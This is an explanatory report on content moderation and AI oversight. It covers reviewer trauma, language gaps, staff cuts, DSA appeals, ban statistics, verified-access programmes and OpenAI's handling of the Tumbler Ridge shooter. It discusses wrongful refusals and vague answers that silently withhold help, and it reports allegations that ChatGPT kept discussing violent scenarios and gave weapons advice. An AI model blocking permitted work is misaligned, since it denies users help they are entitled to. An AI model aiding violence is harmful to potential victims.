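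Researchers have tested a few protective measures. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, changed how images were displayed in a working review operation and compared reviewers' mood, speed and accuracy before and after. Showing images in greyscale significantly reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested six designs with paid online workers. Designs that let people uncover parts of a blurred image reduced the emotional impact without making the work slower or less accurate. Both studies measured short-term effects, so they do not establish that greyscale or blurred images prevent PTSD in long-term reviewers.

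Companies have adopted counselling with less evidence that it works. The 2020 settlement required weekly sessions with a mental health professional, monthly group therapy, and tools that mute videos and show them in black and white. Meta says its contracts with outsourcing companies require psychological support, which can include individual and group sessions and a 24-hour support programme, but it doesn't report how many reviewers use these services or whether they recover. Rotation, which moves people between distressing and milder queues, is also sensible but has had little direct testing. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger and colleagues, 2021) had to draw on research into other jobs that involve trauma.

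Automation might protect reviewers by keeping the worst material away from them. Meta wants its new AI systems to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, and the 43 specialists whom Kelley and colleagues consulted also hoped that generative AI would improve reviewers' wellbeing. The effect will depend on which cases are left for people. If software takes the easy ones, reviewers could see fewer items a day but spend more of their time on disturbing ones.

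### Too few people who knew the language

Reviewers can't judge posts they can't read, no matter how much time they have. Facebook learned this in Myanmar, where it grew rapidly in the 2010s. In August 2017, the army began a campaign of violence that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred there and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective.

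The Reuters investigation *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018) found that only two of the people reviewing Facebook posts in early 2015 could speak Burmese. By June 2018, a contractor in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people reviewing posts from Myanmar's 18 million users. In August 2018, Reuters still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims.

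Software could not make up for the shortage. Facebook's translation tool turned a Burmese call to kill Rohingya into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Many phones in Myanmar also stored Burmese text in a non-standard form, which Facebook's systems had difficulty processing.

Facebook accepted in November 2018 that it had not done enough in Myanmar. By then it had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers. It reported that it had found 63% of the hate speech it removed there before any user complained, up from 13% in late 2017. Facebook had improved its software while hiring reviewers, so the figures do not show which helped more. They also leave out the hate speech Facebook never found.

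Some of the EU's smaller languages still have few reviewers. The table combines Meta's figures for reviewers and users in the first half of 2025. The last column shows the share of automated removals on Facebook that Meta later reversed.

| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users in the main EU countries | Users per reviewer | Automated removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 41,000 | 6.8% |
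| German | 635 | 37.1 million | 58,000 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 106,000 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 181,000 | 9.7% |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 200,000 | 8.0% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 367,000 | 10.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | under 1 million | under 333,000 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | under 1 million | under 1 million | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | not comparable | not applicable | 6.3% |

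Latvian had more users per reviewer than the roughly 300,000 that Burmese had in 2018. The ratio suggests how little human capacity Meta would have if a crisis suddenly filled the Latvian queue, although the two situations are very different, since Latvia is at peace and software now does more of the work. Maltese is even more exposed, since one full-time reviewer covers only about 40 of the 168 hours in a week.

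Reviewer totals can make coverage of smaller languages look better than it is, because they include widely spoken languages. Meta listed 7,932 reviewers for the EU's official languages, but almost two thirds worked in Spanish or Portuguese, and Meta also uses reviewers in those languages for content from outside the EU. Another 4,600 around the world handled material that requires no particular language, such as nudity, so they can't help with a threat written in Maltese.

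The reversal rates do not consistently rise or fall with the number of reviewers. Italian had 343 reviewers and a rate of 23.1%, while Irish had none and a rate of 6.3%. A low rate might mean that the software makes few mistakes, or that few users complain and nobody who understands the language rechecks the decisions. Meta describes the measure as only a rough indicator, because some posts are restored even though removing them was not a mistake, and some errors go uncorrected.

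Better evidence would be precision and recall for each language, which the EU now requires from the largest platforms. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram supplied figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X supplied them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. YouTube also listed 6,024 reviewers without a specific language and did not explain what they did. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of moderation under the DSA, notes that the law does not even require platforms to state the language of the content they moderate.

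TikTok also moved towards moderators who were not assigned to a specific language. Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, reported that the company added such moderators in the first half of 2024 while reducing the number who worked in English, French and German. It had no moderators for Maltese or Irish.

Language models could help here, because a company can use them in languages for which it has hired nobody. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how often they are right in each language. To find out how often they are right in Latvian, the company still needs someone who reads Latvian to check their decisions.

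### What happened when companies cut staff

X, formerly Twitter, made large staff cuts before language models could take over much of the work. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, required the company to provide staffing figures and published them in January 2024. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it cut its trust and safety staff by 30% worldwide, the moderators it employed directly by 52%, and the engineers who worked on trust and safety by 80%.

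X's median response time to users' reports of hateful conduct also rose, by 20% for public posts and 75% for direct messages. Having fewer staff is an obvious explanation, though other changes at X may have contributed. The result for direct messages is particularly relevant to chatbots, whose conversations are also private.

TikTok and Meta have since cut reviewers while relying more on AI. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 for the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%, according to Social Media Today. The latest count was 64 higher than the previous one, so the fall had happened by the end of 2025. TikTok's EU audience grew by 9 million in the first half of 2026, to 189 million. The cuts have continued to cause disputes, and *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes dismissed workers fighting back.

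Meta's EU moderation staff fell more recently, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in the next report, a drop of 23%, according to Social Media Today. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reported that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers as the platforms turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere. The fall in European headcount therefore does not measure how many people AI has replaced.

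heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a Financial Times report that language models had taken over half of all requests for human review at Meta. The company planned to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to quality, saying that in tests since March its models have made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

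Some Meta employees describe a different result. They told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were trying to run moderation, some with half their former staff (interviews summarised in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One employee said they had tried to contact colleagues about a problem and found that their teams no longer existed. The employees also said the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up.

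Meta's test results and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. A 13% reduction in mistakes is an average, and an average over billions of posts would hardly change if the models did badly in Latvian. Besides deciding cases, reviewers notice when a new slur appears or a rule produces absurd results, and a test that compares decisions on a fixed set of posts does not measure that work.

*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, more than six times the earlier monthly rate. The group may have received more reports as it became better known, so the increase is weak evidence about Meta's error rate. Meta denies political bias and says users can appeal.

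X took longer to answer reports, but automated systems usually act quickly, so replacing reviewers with AI carries a different risk. *Trading nuance for scale?* found that automated moderation on large platforms was associated with faster and more uniform enforcement, and manual moderation with longer delays and more attention to differences between countries. A company that replaces people with software may therefore have short queues and still make more mistakes in the places it understands least.

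### Reviewers at AI companies

The labelling work that OpenAI outsourced to Kenya had much in common with platform moderation, and the contractor was again Sama. Perrigo (2023), in the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*, reported take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Workers said they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them well over 1,000 words long. Sama said workers had to label 70 passages per shift.

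Adults read English at about 240 words a minute, so 250 passages of 500 words would take almost nine hours to read, leaving no time to decide on the labels. The material was also distressing, even though it was text. One worker told TIME of recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. Sama offered counselling, but workers said the pressure to be productive made sessions rare. The company ended the work in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned.

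The people who now review flagged ChatGPT conversations do a different job, because they judge what real users may be about to do. OpenAI has said more about the review procedure than about the reviewers. It has stated in its help pages that outside contractors may view users' content under confidentiality obligations. An outsider could judge whether the reviewers can cope only by knowing how many there are, which languages they read and how long they spend on each case.

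Conversations take much longer to review than posts. A person can read about 600 words in two and a half minutes. The conversation in which a man asked ChatGPT about his former business partner over several evenings could easily have run to 20,000 words, which would take about 84 minutes to read. A reviewer with a platform's quota would see his message about the lock and perhaps the one in which he wrote that it ends tonight, but not the earlier questions that made them alarming. If each of the 18,550 flags from the second filter took an hour to review, the company would need about 2,300 reviewers a day instead of 93.

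Logs from AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are even harder to review. A log may record hundreds of commands, files and web pages, and only one step may be harmful. Recognising it can require a programmer or a security specialist, so the company cannot simply add general reviewers when the queue grows. Reviewers must also stay attentive for long periods while looking for something rare. Mackworth showed in 1948 that people watching a clock-like dial for occasional irregular movements missed more of them after the first half-hour.

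AI providers can reduce the amount of reading by having a model summarise the logs first. Anthropic's *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (2025) describes a method in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries, so that people can look for patterns across many sessions. But a summary can leave out the one command that mattered, so reviewers need to be able to open the original log, and the company needs people to read a random sample of logs in full to find out what the summaries miss. Both tasks require regular breaks and quotas based on the amount of reading, because a target of 200 cases a day would push reviewers to trust the summaries.

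## What do appeals reveal about wrong decisions?

When a company reverses a decision on appeal, the original decision was usually a mistake, so appeals show that mistakes happen and often what kind they are. They are a poor guide to how many mistakes the company makes, because most people never appeal and those who do are not typical.

### Three levels of appeal

In the EU, a platform that removes a post or closes an account has to tell the user how to contest the decision. Users can first complain to the platform itself under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, and the platform must review its decision promptly. People can also complain when they report a post and the platform leaves it up. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms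 reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025. Among the 45.3 million complaints with reported outcomes, companies reversed their decisions in 39.1%. The apparent rise may not be real, because Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without disclosing their outcomes. If all of those failed, the share would be 28%. Reversal rates also differ greatly between services.

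| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |

SHEIN, an online shop, is unlikely to be wrong nine times out of ten when it removes a product. Sellers probably complain mostly when they can show that the product is allowed. YouTube's low rate may partly reflect many weak complaints, since it suspended users about 1.5 million times in those six months for complaints it considered clearly unfounded.

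A user who is still unhappy can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body under Article 21, or to a court. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that national authorities certify these bodies, which must be independent of the platforms, and that users choose one that handles their language and type of dispute. The platform doesn't have to follow the ruling, but it must engage with the process in good faith. The largest platforms reported only 14,989 of these disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints they had decided themselves.

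The EU now has eleven out-of-court dispute bodies, all free for users, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). The platform pays even when it wins. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a different design in a laboratory game in 2018 and 2019, and found that outside appeals made platforms' decisions more accurate. In their game, the ruling was binding, and people who complained paid a fee that they got back only if they won. Such a fee discourages hopeless complaints. Without one, Sullivan and colleagues argue, the system encourages quantity over quality. They write from the perspective of an industry working group whose members pay for the disputes, but they are right that the experiment doesn't show how well the EU's version works.

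Meta's Oversight Board is the third level, and it covers only Meta's services. It picks a small number of users' cases and also answers broader questions from Meta in policy advisory opinions. Meta has committed to following the Board's ruling on a particular post, but it can reject the Board's wider recommendations. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes a 2026 ruling on two videos of sexual harassment on public transport, one from India and one from Brazil. The Board used them to argue that Meta should make more exceptions for posts that raise awareness and give its reviewers clearer guidance. The two cases were numbered 32 and 33 for the year, and at that pace the Board can influence Meta's rules but can hardly affect its error rate directly.

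### Rulings made without seeing the post

Appeals Centre Europe is a settlement body in Dublin for disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and a few other services. When it accepts a case, it asks the platform for the disputed post. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the results for the year to March 2026.

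| Ruling | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Platform was right, after a review of the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Platform was wrong, after a review of the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Default ruling for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the 2,907 rulings it made after a review. Only these rulings are evidence about the quality of moderation. Including the default rulings would raise the users' success rate to 88%, but that figure would mostly reflect how rarely platforms sent the content.

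Other published success rates seem to mix the two kinds of ruling. Maynard found that 85.5% of the out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform, and suggested that only the strongest cases get that far or that platforms judge themselves too generously. Default rulings are a third explanation, and probably account for much of the rate. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights, reports on disputes at that Berlin settlement body. Of the disputes about restricted content in which the platform should have supplied information, 66% were decided because that information was missing, and nearly all of those rulings favoured the user.

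The 59% also combines very different disputes.

| What the user challenged | Rulings after a review | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of their content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| A decision to leave reported content up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of their account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Account suspensions are the closest match to an AI provider's bans, but they are also the decisions we have the least evidence about. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but rarely got to see the content. Some platforms said they couldn't find it, and others sent the short biography from the user's profile, which is useless for judging whether the user broke a rule.

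A few complainants can shift appeal results. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, reports that three organisations brought more than 1,000 disputes about harmful posts that platforms had left up, and that the centre overturned 68% of the decisions it could review. These groups specialise in problems such as antisemitism and know what breaks the rules. Their success rate is evidence that platforms miss many hateful posts, but it doesn't show what share of all reported posts they misjudge.

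The centre's next report, published in November 2026, covers the year to September, overlapping the previous report by six months. The centre received 43,000 disputes in that year. According to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026), it initially accepted more than 19,600 and saw the content in nearly 5,000 of the cases it ruled on. It overturned the platform's decision in 74% of those.

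The rise from 59% to 74% came partly from a change in the mix of cases. Reported scams that platforms had left up accounted for only 45 reviewed cases in the May report but more than 1,000 in the November one, and Appeals Centre Europe found that 86% of them broke the rules. Without the scams, the overall rate would still be about 71%, so either the remaining cases were stronger or the platforms had judged them less accurately. The centre's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) also criticises Google for sending only two of the more than 850 items it had requested.

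Platforms do not always carry out a ruling in the user's favor. Eder and colleagues report that the outcome matched User Rights' ruling in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but in about 13% at Meta's services. An outside study that the European Commission published in November 2026 lists sharing case information and carrying out rulings among five problem areas (*Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*).

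### What Anthropic's appeal figures can and cannot show

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes how many accounts it bans and how many banned users appeal. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the totals for the first half of 2026, which are much larger than those it published for the second half of 2025.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
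| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Reversals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The last line would mean that Anthropic is wrong about one ban in 270 only if every wrongly banned user appealed and won. Some will have opened a new account or switched to another chatbot instead. Others may have appealed and lost, perhaps because they couldn't prove their innocence. The number of wrong bans depends heavily on how many users fall into these two groups.

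| Share of wrongly banned users who appealed and won | Wrong bans, January–June 2026 | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| All | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 1 in 2 | 84,000 | 0.74% |
| 1 in 10 | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 50 | 2.1 million | 18% |

All four rows fit the published figures. Even the first row is a minimum only if every reversal corrected a real mistake, but staff may sometimes restore an account out of leniency.

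The 10.6% is no better as an error rate. If the people who appealed were a random sample of everybody Anthropic banned, it would be correct and would imply about 1.2 million wrong bans. But people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, which raises the figure, while a spammer with a thousand accounts can easily submit a thousand appeals, which lowers it. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

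The bans also have different grounds. According to Anthropic, these include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and creating an account from a country where Claude isn't available. The published total doesn't separate them. Suppose 10 million of the 11.4 million bans were for location or for fake accounts created in bulk, and nobody appealed those bans. All 42,000 reversals would then come from the other 1.4 million bans, and 3% of those would have been reversed, compared with 0.37% of all bans. With a mix like this, a company could nearly halve its apparent error rate by doubling the bans that nobody appeals, without making fewer mistakes.

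This makes the change between the two periods hard to interpret. Bans rose about eightfold and reversals almost 25-fold. Anthropic may have started banning more innocent people, or its staff may have become more lenient or worked through a backlog of older appeals. Slow replies also complicate the comparison, because an appeal made in June may not get an answer until July.

These figures leave out harm that Anthropic missed, because a fraudster whose account stays open has no reason to appeal. Platforms learn about some of their misses through appeals, since a user who reports a hateful post can challenge the decision to leave it up. Such challenges made up most of the rulings that Appeals Centre Europe based on a review. A private conversation with a chatbot usually has no other user present who could report it.

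### How random re-review would measure error

To measure how often it bans people wrongly, a company has to check bans that nobody appealed. It would draw a random sample and give each case to experienced reviewers who don't know that the user was banned. They would need the evidence that was available when the user was banned and enough time to read it. Two reviewers could judge each case separately, as Meta sometimes does when it samples its removals.

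Suppose Anthropic checked 2,000 of the 11.4 million bans this way and found 60 wrong. The estimated error rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 3.8%, or roughly 260,000 to 430,000 wrong bans. This estimate would be far more precise than any the appeals can provide.

A single sample of all bans could still miss the important errors. If nine in ten bans were for location, only about 200 of the 2,000 sampled cases would involve anything else, and a serious problem with, say, the violence classifier might show up in only two or three of them. The company would do better to sample the bans on each ground separately and weight the results by the number of bans on that ground. It could also sample by language. To find harm it had missed, it would have to sample accounts it had not banned.

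Random re-review would also make the appeal figures more useful. If it found wrong bans in every language but almost all appeals came from English speakers, the company would know that its appeal process was hard to use in other languages. But reviewers can share the blind spots of the people who made the original decisions, so the company should occasionally have outsiders judge part of the sample.

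### Extra review for prominent users

Meta has also tried to catch some mistakes before they affect anyone. Its cross-check programme added human review when Meta's systems found that certain users had broken a rule. The programme became widely known in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for an opinion on it.

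The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* describes the program's two parts. In the first, Meta kept lists of accounts guaranteed extra review, including those of governments, news organisations, celebrities and business partners. A post from one of these accounts could go through up to five reviews before Meta removed it. If any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up. In the second, which Meta introduced in 2021, an algorithm picked out any user's posts that Meta might be about to remove by mistake.

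Posts stayed visible while they waited for review. Decisions on listed users took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that a post gets most of its views soon after it goes up, so a late removal prevents little of the harm. The footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and the video reportedly drew 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram before Meta took it down, a delay Meta blamed on a backlog.

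The Oversight Board also objected to unequal treatment. Ordinary users' posts rarely reached staff who could consider the context or make an exception for newsworthy material. At the time, only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had identified for enforcement reached these staff through the cross-check programme. Business partners had a clear route onto the programme's lists, while journalists and human rights groups did not. The Board concluded that the programme appeared to serve business concerns more than human rights. It made 32 recommendations, including that Meta publish criteria for the lists and immediately hide the most serious violations.

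The extra reviews nonetheless found many mistakes. Between 30% and 90% of the listed users' posts turned out to break no rule, depending on the period. Among the posts that the algorithm picked, the share was about 80% in early 2022 and 70% that spring. Because the algorithm selected likely mistakes, these are not error rates for Facebook as a whole, but they show that software can find wrong decisions without an appeal. Meta had too few reviewers to use it fully. If nobody looked at a selected post within two to four days, Meta removed it, even though most such posts were probably harmless.

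Meta never showed the Oversight Board that it tracked whether cross-check's decisions were more accurate than those from its normal review. Meta has kept the list-based part of cross-check, which it renamed Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024.

### Verified access for security and biology researchers

AI providers also treat some users differently, but for a better reason. A filter can't distinguish a security engineer's question from a criminal's if both use the same words. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the company's Cyber Verification Program, which reduces safeguards for vetted defenders.

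The programme has three levels, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, and Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems (Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*). Applicants verify their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have suitable security controls (Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*). Some requests, such as help with developing ransomware, stay blocked for everyone.

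OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that vetted experts could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. Biomedical research organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2 but offered to vetted users.

These programmes avoid one of cross-check's worst faults, because users apply for them and know they have been accepted. Admission also depends mainly on people's work, whereas Meta considered how much trouble a mistake might cause its executives. But verification favours people backed by an institution. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* also excludes organisations whose conversations Anthropic doesn't store, which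 may include some with the best reasons for secrecy.

The risks also differ. Other people can report a celebrity's harmful post because it is public, but if a verified user turns malicious or somebody steals their account, the model may help with an attack that nobody else sees. Vetting therefore cannot replace monitoring, and providers should measure misuse and wrongful blocks separately for verified users and everybody else. Meta did not compare error rates, so nobody could know whether cross-check was worth its delays.

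### Can individual appeals repair a faulty system?

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks regulators expect far too much from appeals. In an earlier article, *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she argued that platforms will always make mistakes, and that the useful questions are how many mistakes are acceptable and which kinds are preferable. An appeal about a single post can't answer either question.

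*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that the most important moderation decisions are made when a company designs its software and rules, before reviewers judge individual posts. It criticizes regulators and scholars for tending to imagine moderation as a court system in which reviewers apply laws to one post after another. On Douek's account, giving users more and more rights to challenge individual outcomes then produces "accountability theatre". Douek argues that regulators should examine the design choices, and do so continually because the system changes constantly.

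The arithmetic supports Douek. Suppose a badly adjusted classifier wrongly bans 100,000 people. If 3.5% of them appeal and all win, the company restores 3,500 accounts and 96,500 people stay banned. The classifier will keep making the same mistake until somebody fixes it.

In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) replied that hardly anybody holds the simple view Douek attacks, and that scholars had described moderation as a complex system for years. Klonick's more important objection is that individual decisions are part of the system, so nobody can understand it without examining them. Treating systemic oversight and the review of individual decisions as alternatives could also weaken protections for users that campaigners had fought hard to win. A reversal is valuable to a person who has lost an account, and perhaps years of work with it, even if the company learns nothing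 from it.

Appeals can also expose patterns, but so far there is much better evidence that they reveal faults than that companies repair them. Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, says the disputes from the three campaign groups confirmed failures the groups had already raised with platforms, and that the centre passed the examples to the EU's board of digital regulators. In the vast majority of those cases, however, the posts were still online. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use rulings to adjust thresholds or retrain reviewers, but they give no example of a platform whose error rate fell as a result.

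A company could close much of this gap by treating a successful appeal as a reason to search for similar cases. If several users banned under the same rule win their appeals, staff can find everyone else banned under it, including people who never appealed, review a sample of those bans, and restore the accounts in bulk if most of the bans were wrong. This requires the company to record which rule and software version produced each decision.

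### Appealing a refused answer

When an AI provider bans an account, the user knows about it and can ask for it back. A refusal is harder to contest. The model may decline because of its training, or a separate filter may stop it. The model may also give a vague answer that leaves out the important part, and the user may never notice. Most people who notice will rephrase the question or give up, so refusals produce even fewer complaints than bans.

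EU law is unlikely to help much with appeals against an AI system's refusals. Out-of-court dispute bodies review platforms' decisions about content and accounts, and a refusal doesn't remove content or an account. In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a different category from the platforms it added at the same time (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Anthropic reports under the Digital Services Act only on certain features of Claude.ai.

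The nearest thing to an appeal is a form for members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In an email to a member, Anthropic (2026) said that users who believe a filter has wrongly blocked permitted work can submit the details, and staff will review the block and use the feedback to improve the safeguards. Everyone else can press a feedback button, but they don't receive a decision.

A proper appeal would start by telling the user clearly that the system had withheld an answer and which broad rule it had applied. The user could then submit that exchange with an explanation, and the company would need permission to keep and read it. Speed matters much more than it does for a ban. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, which is too long for a student with an essay due or a hospital trying to stop an attack. A second model with access to the whole conversation could decide most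 cases within seconds and pass the difficult ones to a person.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If a filter blocked the answer by mistake, the company can release it. If the model refused because of its training, restoring one answer does little for the next person who asks, so the developers need to add the case to their tests and correct the model. If the answer is safe only for certain people, those users need to verify who they are and what they do before they get it, because a criminal can write a convincing explanation.

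An appeal process for refusals would also need protection against abuse. Somebody could appeal against hundreds of blocks to learn exactly where the limits are, so the notice shouldn't reveal the wording that triggered the filter. But an honest appeal should never count as evidence against the user. Since so few people would appeal, the company should also review a random sample of refusals, including vague answers that users didn't recognise as refusals.

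## When should a flagged case go to senior staff or to the police?

A company needs separate rules for escalating a flagged case to senior staff and for referring it to the police. The threshold for escalation can be low because a false alarm mostly takes up staff time. Referral needs a higher threshold because a false alarm can send the police to an innocent person's home. However, nobody appeals against a decision not to call the police, as a user might against a ban, so the company may find out that it was wrong only after somebody has died. In 2025 OpenAI's reviewers considered a referral and decided against it, and the user later killed eight people.

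### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Another 27 people were injured.

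O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described how the company handled the shooter's ChatGPT account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the shooter's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. It then gave the details to the police.

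Most of what outsiders know about the internal debate comes from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI confirmed to the newspaper that it had considered alerting the police. The rest came from people familiar with the matter, who said the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees had debated what to do. Some of them saw signs of possible real violence and wanted to alert the Canadian police. Management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. O'Leary's letter mentions no disagreement.

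OpenAI has not worded its old threshold consistently. A company statement quoted by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, referred to a "credible or imminent plan", but O'Leary wrote "credible and imminent". This may just be loose drafting, but a believable threat with no date would meet only the first test, so reviewers using different versions could make opposite decisions about the same user.

OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, which no longer require a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. OpenAI made that judgement already knowing what the user had done, so it is weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a stranger who wrote similar things.

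O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the attack. She did not say when the new criteria took effect. If they were in force by January, rechecking accounts already banned for violence might have led OpenAI to report this one in time.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had about eight months to act, but they would also have needed grounds to do so. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has said that OpenAI had a chance to prevent the shooting. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that the authorities are also looking at mental health support and at how the shooter got weapons.

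A later report, the Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), summarises a Mother Jones article which alleged that conversations on the shooter's first account had discussed attacking a real shopping mall, and that ChatGPT continued to discuss violent scenarios on the second account. The magazine did not describe its sources. If it is right about the mall, the reviewers had seen a specific target and lacked only a date. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes a media report from November with similar allegations about the months before the attack.

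### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the authorities. In a letter to the local newspaper, quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), he wrote that he was "deeply sorry".

The apology did not settle the legal claims. Families of victims had already filed seven lawsuits in California, and in September another 30 plaintiffs, including teachers and students from the school, joined them, bringing the total to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new claims, accusing it of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). On 21 September the province announced its own suit in California (Mall (2026), *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*), over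 OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities (Moon (2026), *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the cases brought by victims and families, arguing that courts in British Columbia are better placed to hear them because they involve the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A ruling on that point would decide where the cases are heard, but not whether OpenAI was negligent. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, said in September that every company it had asked for information about the attack had complied.

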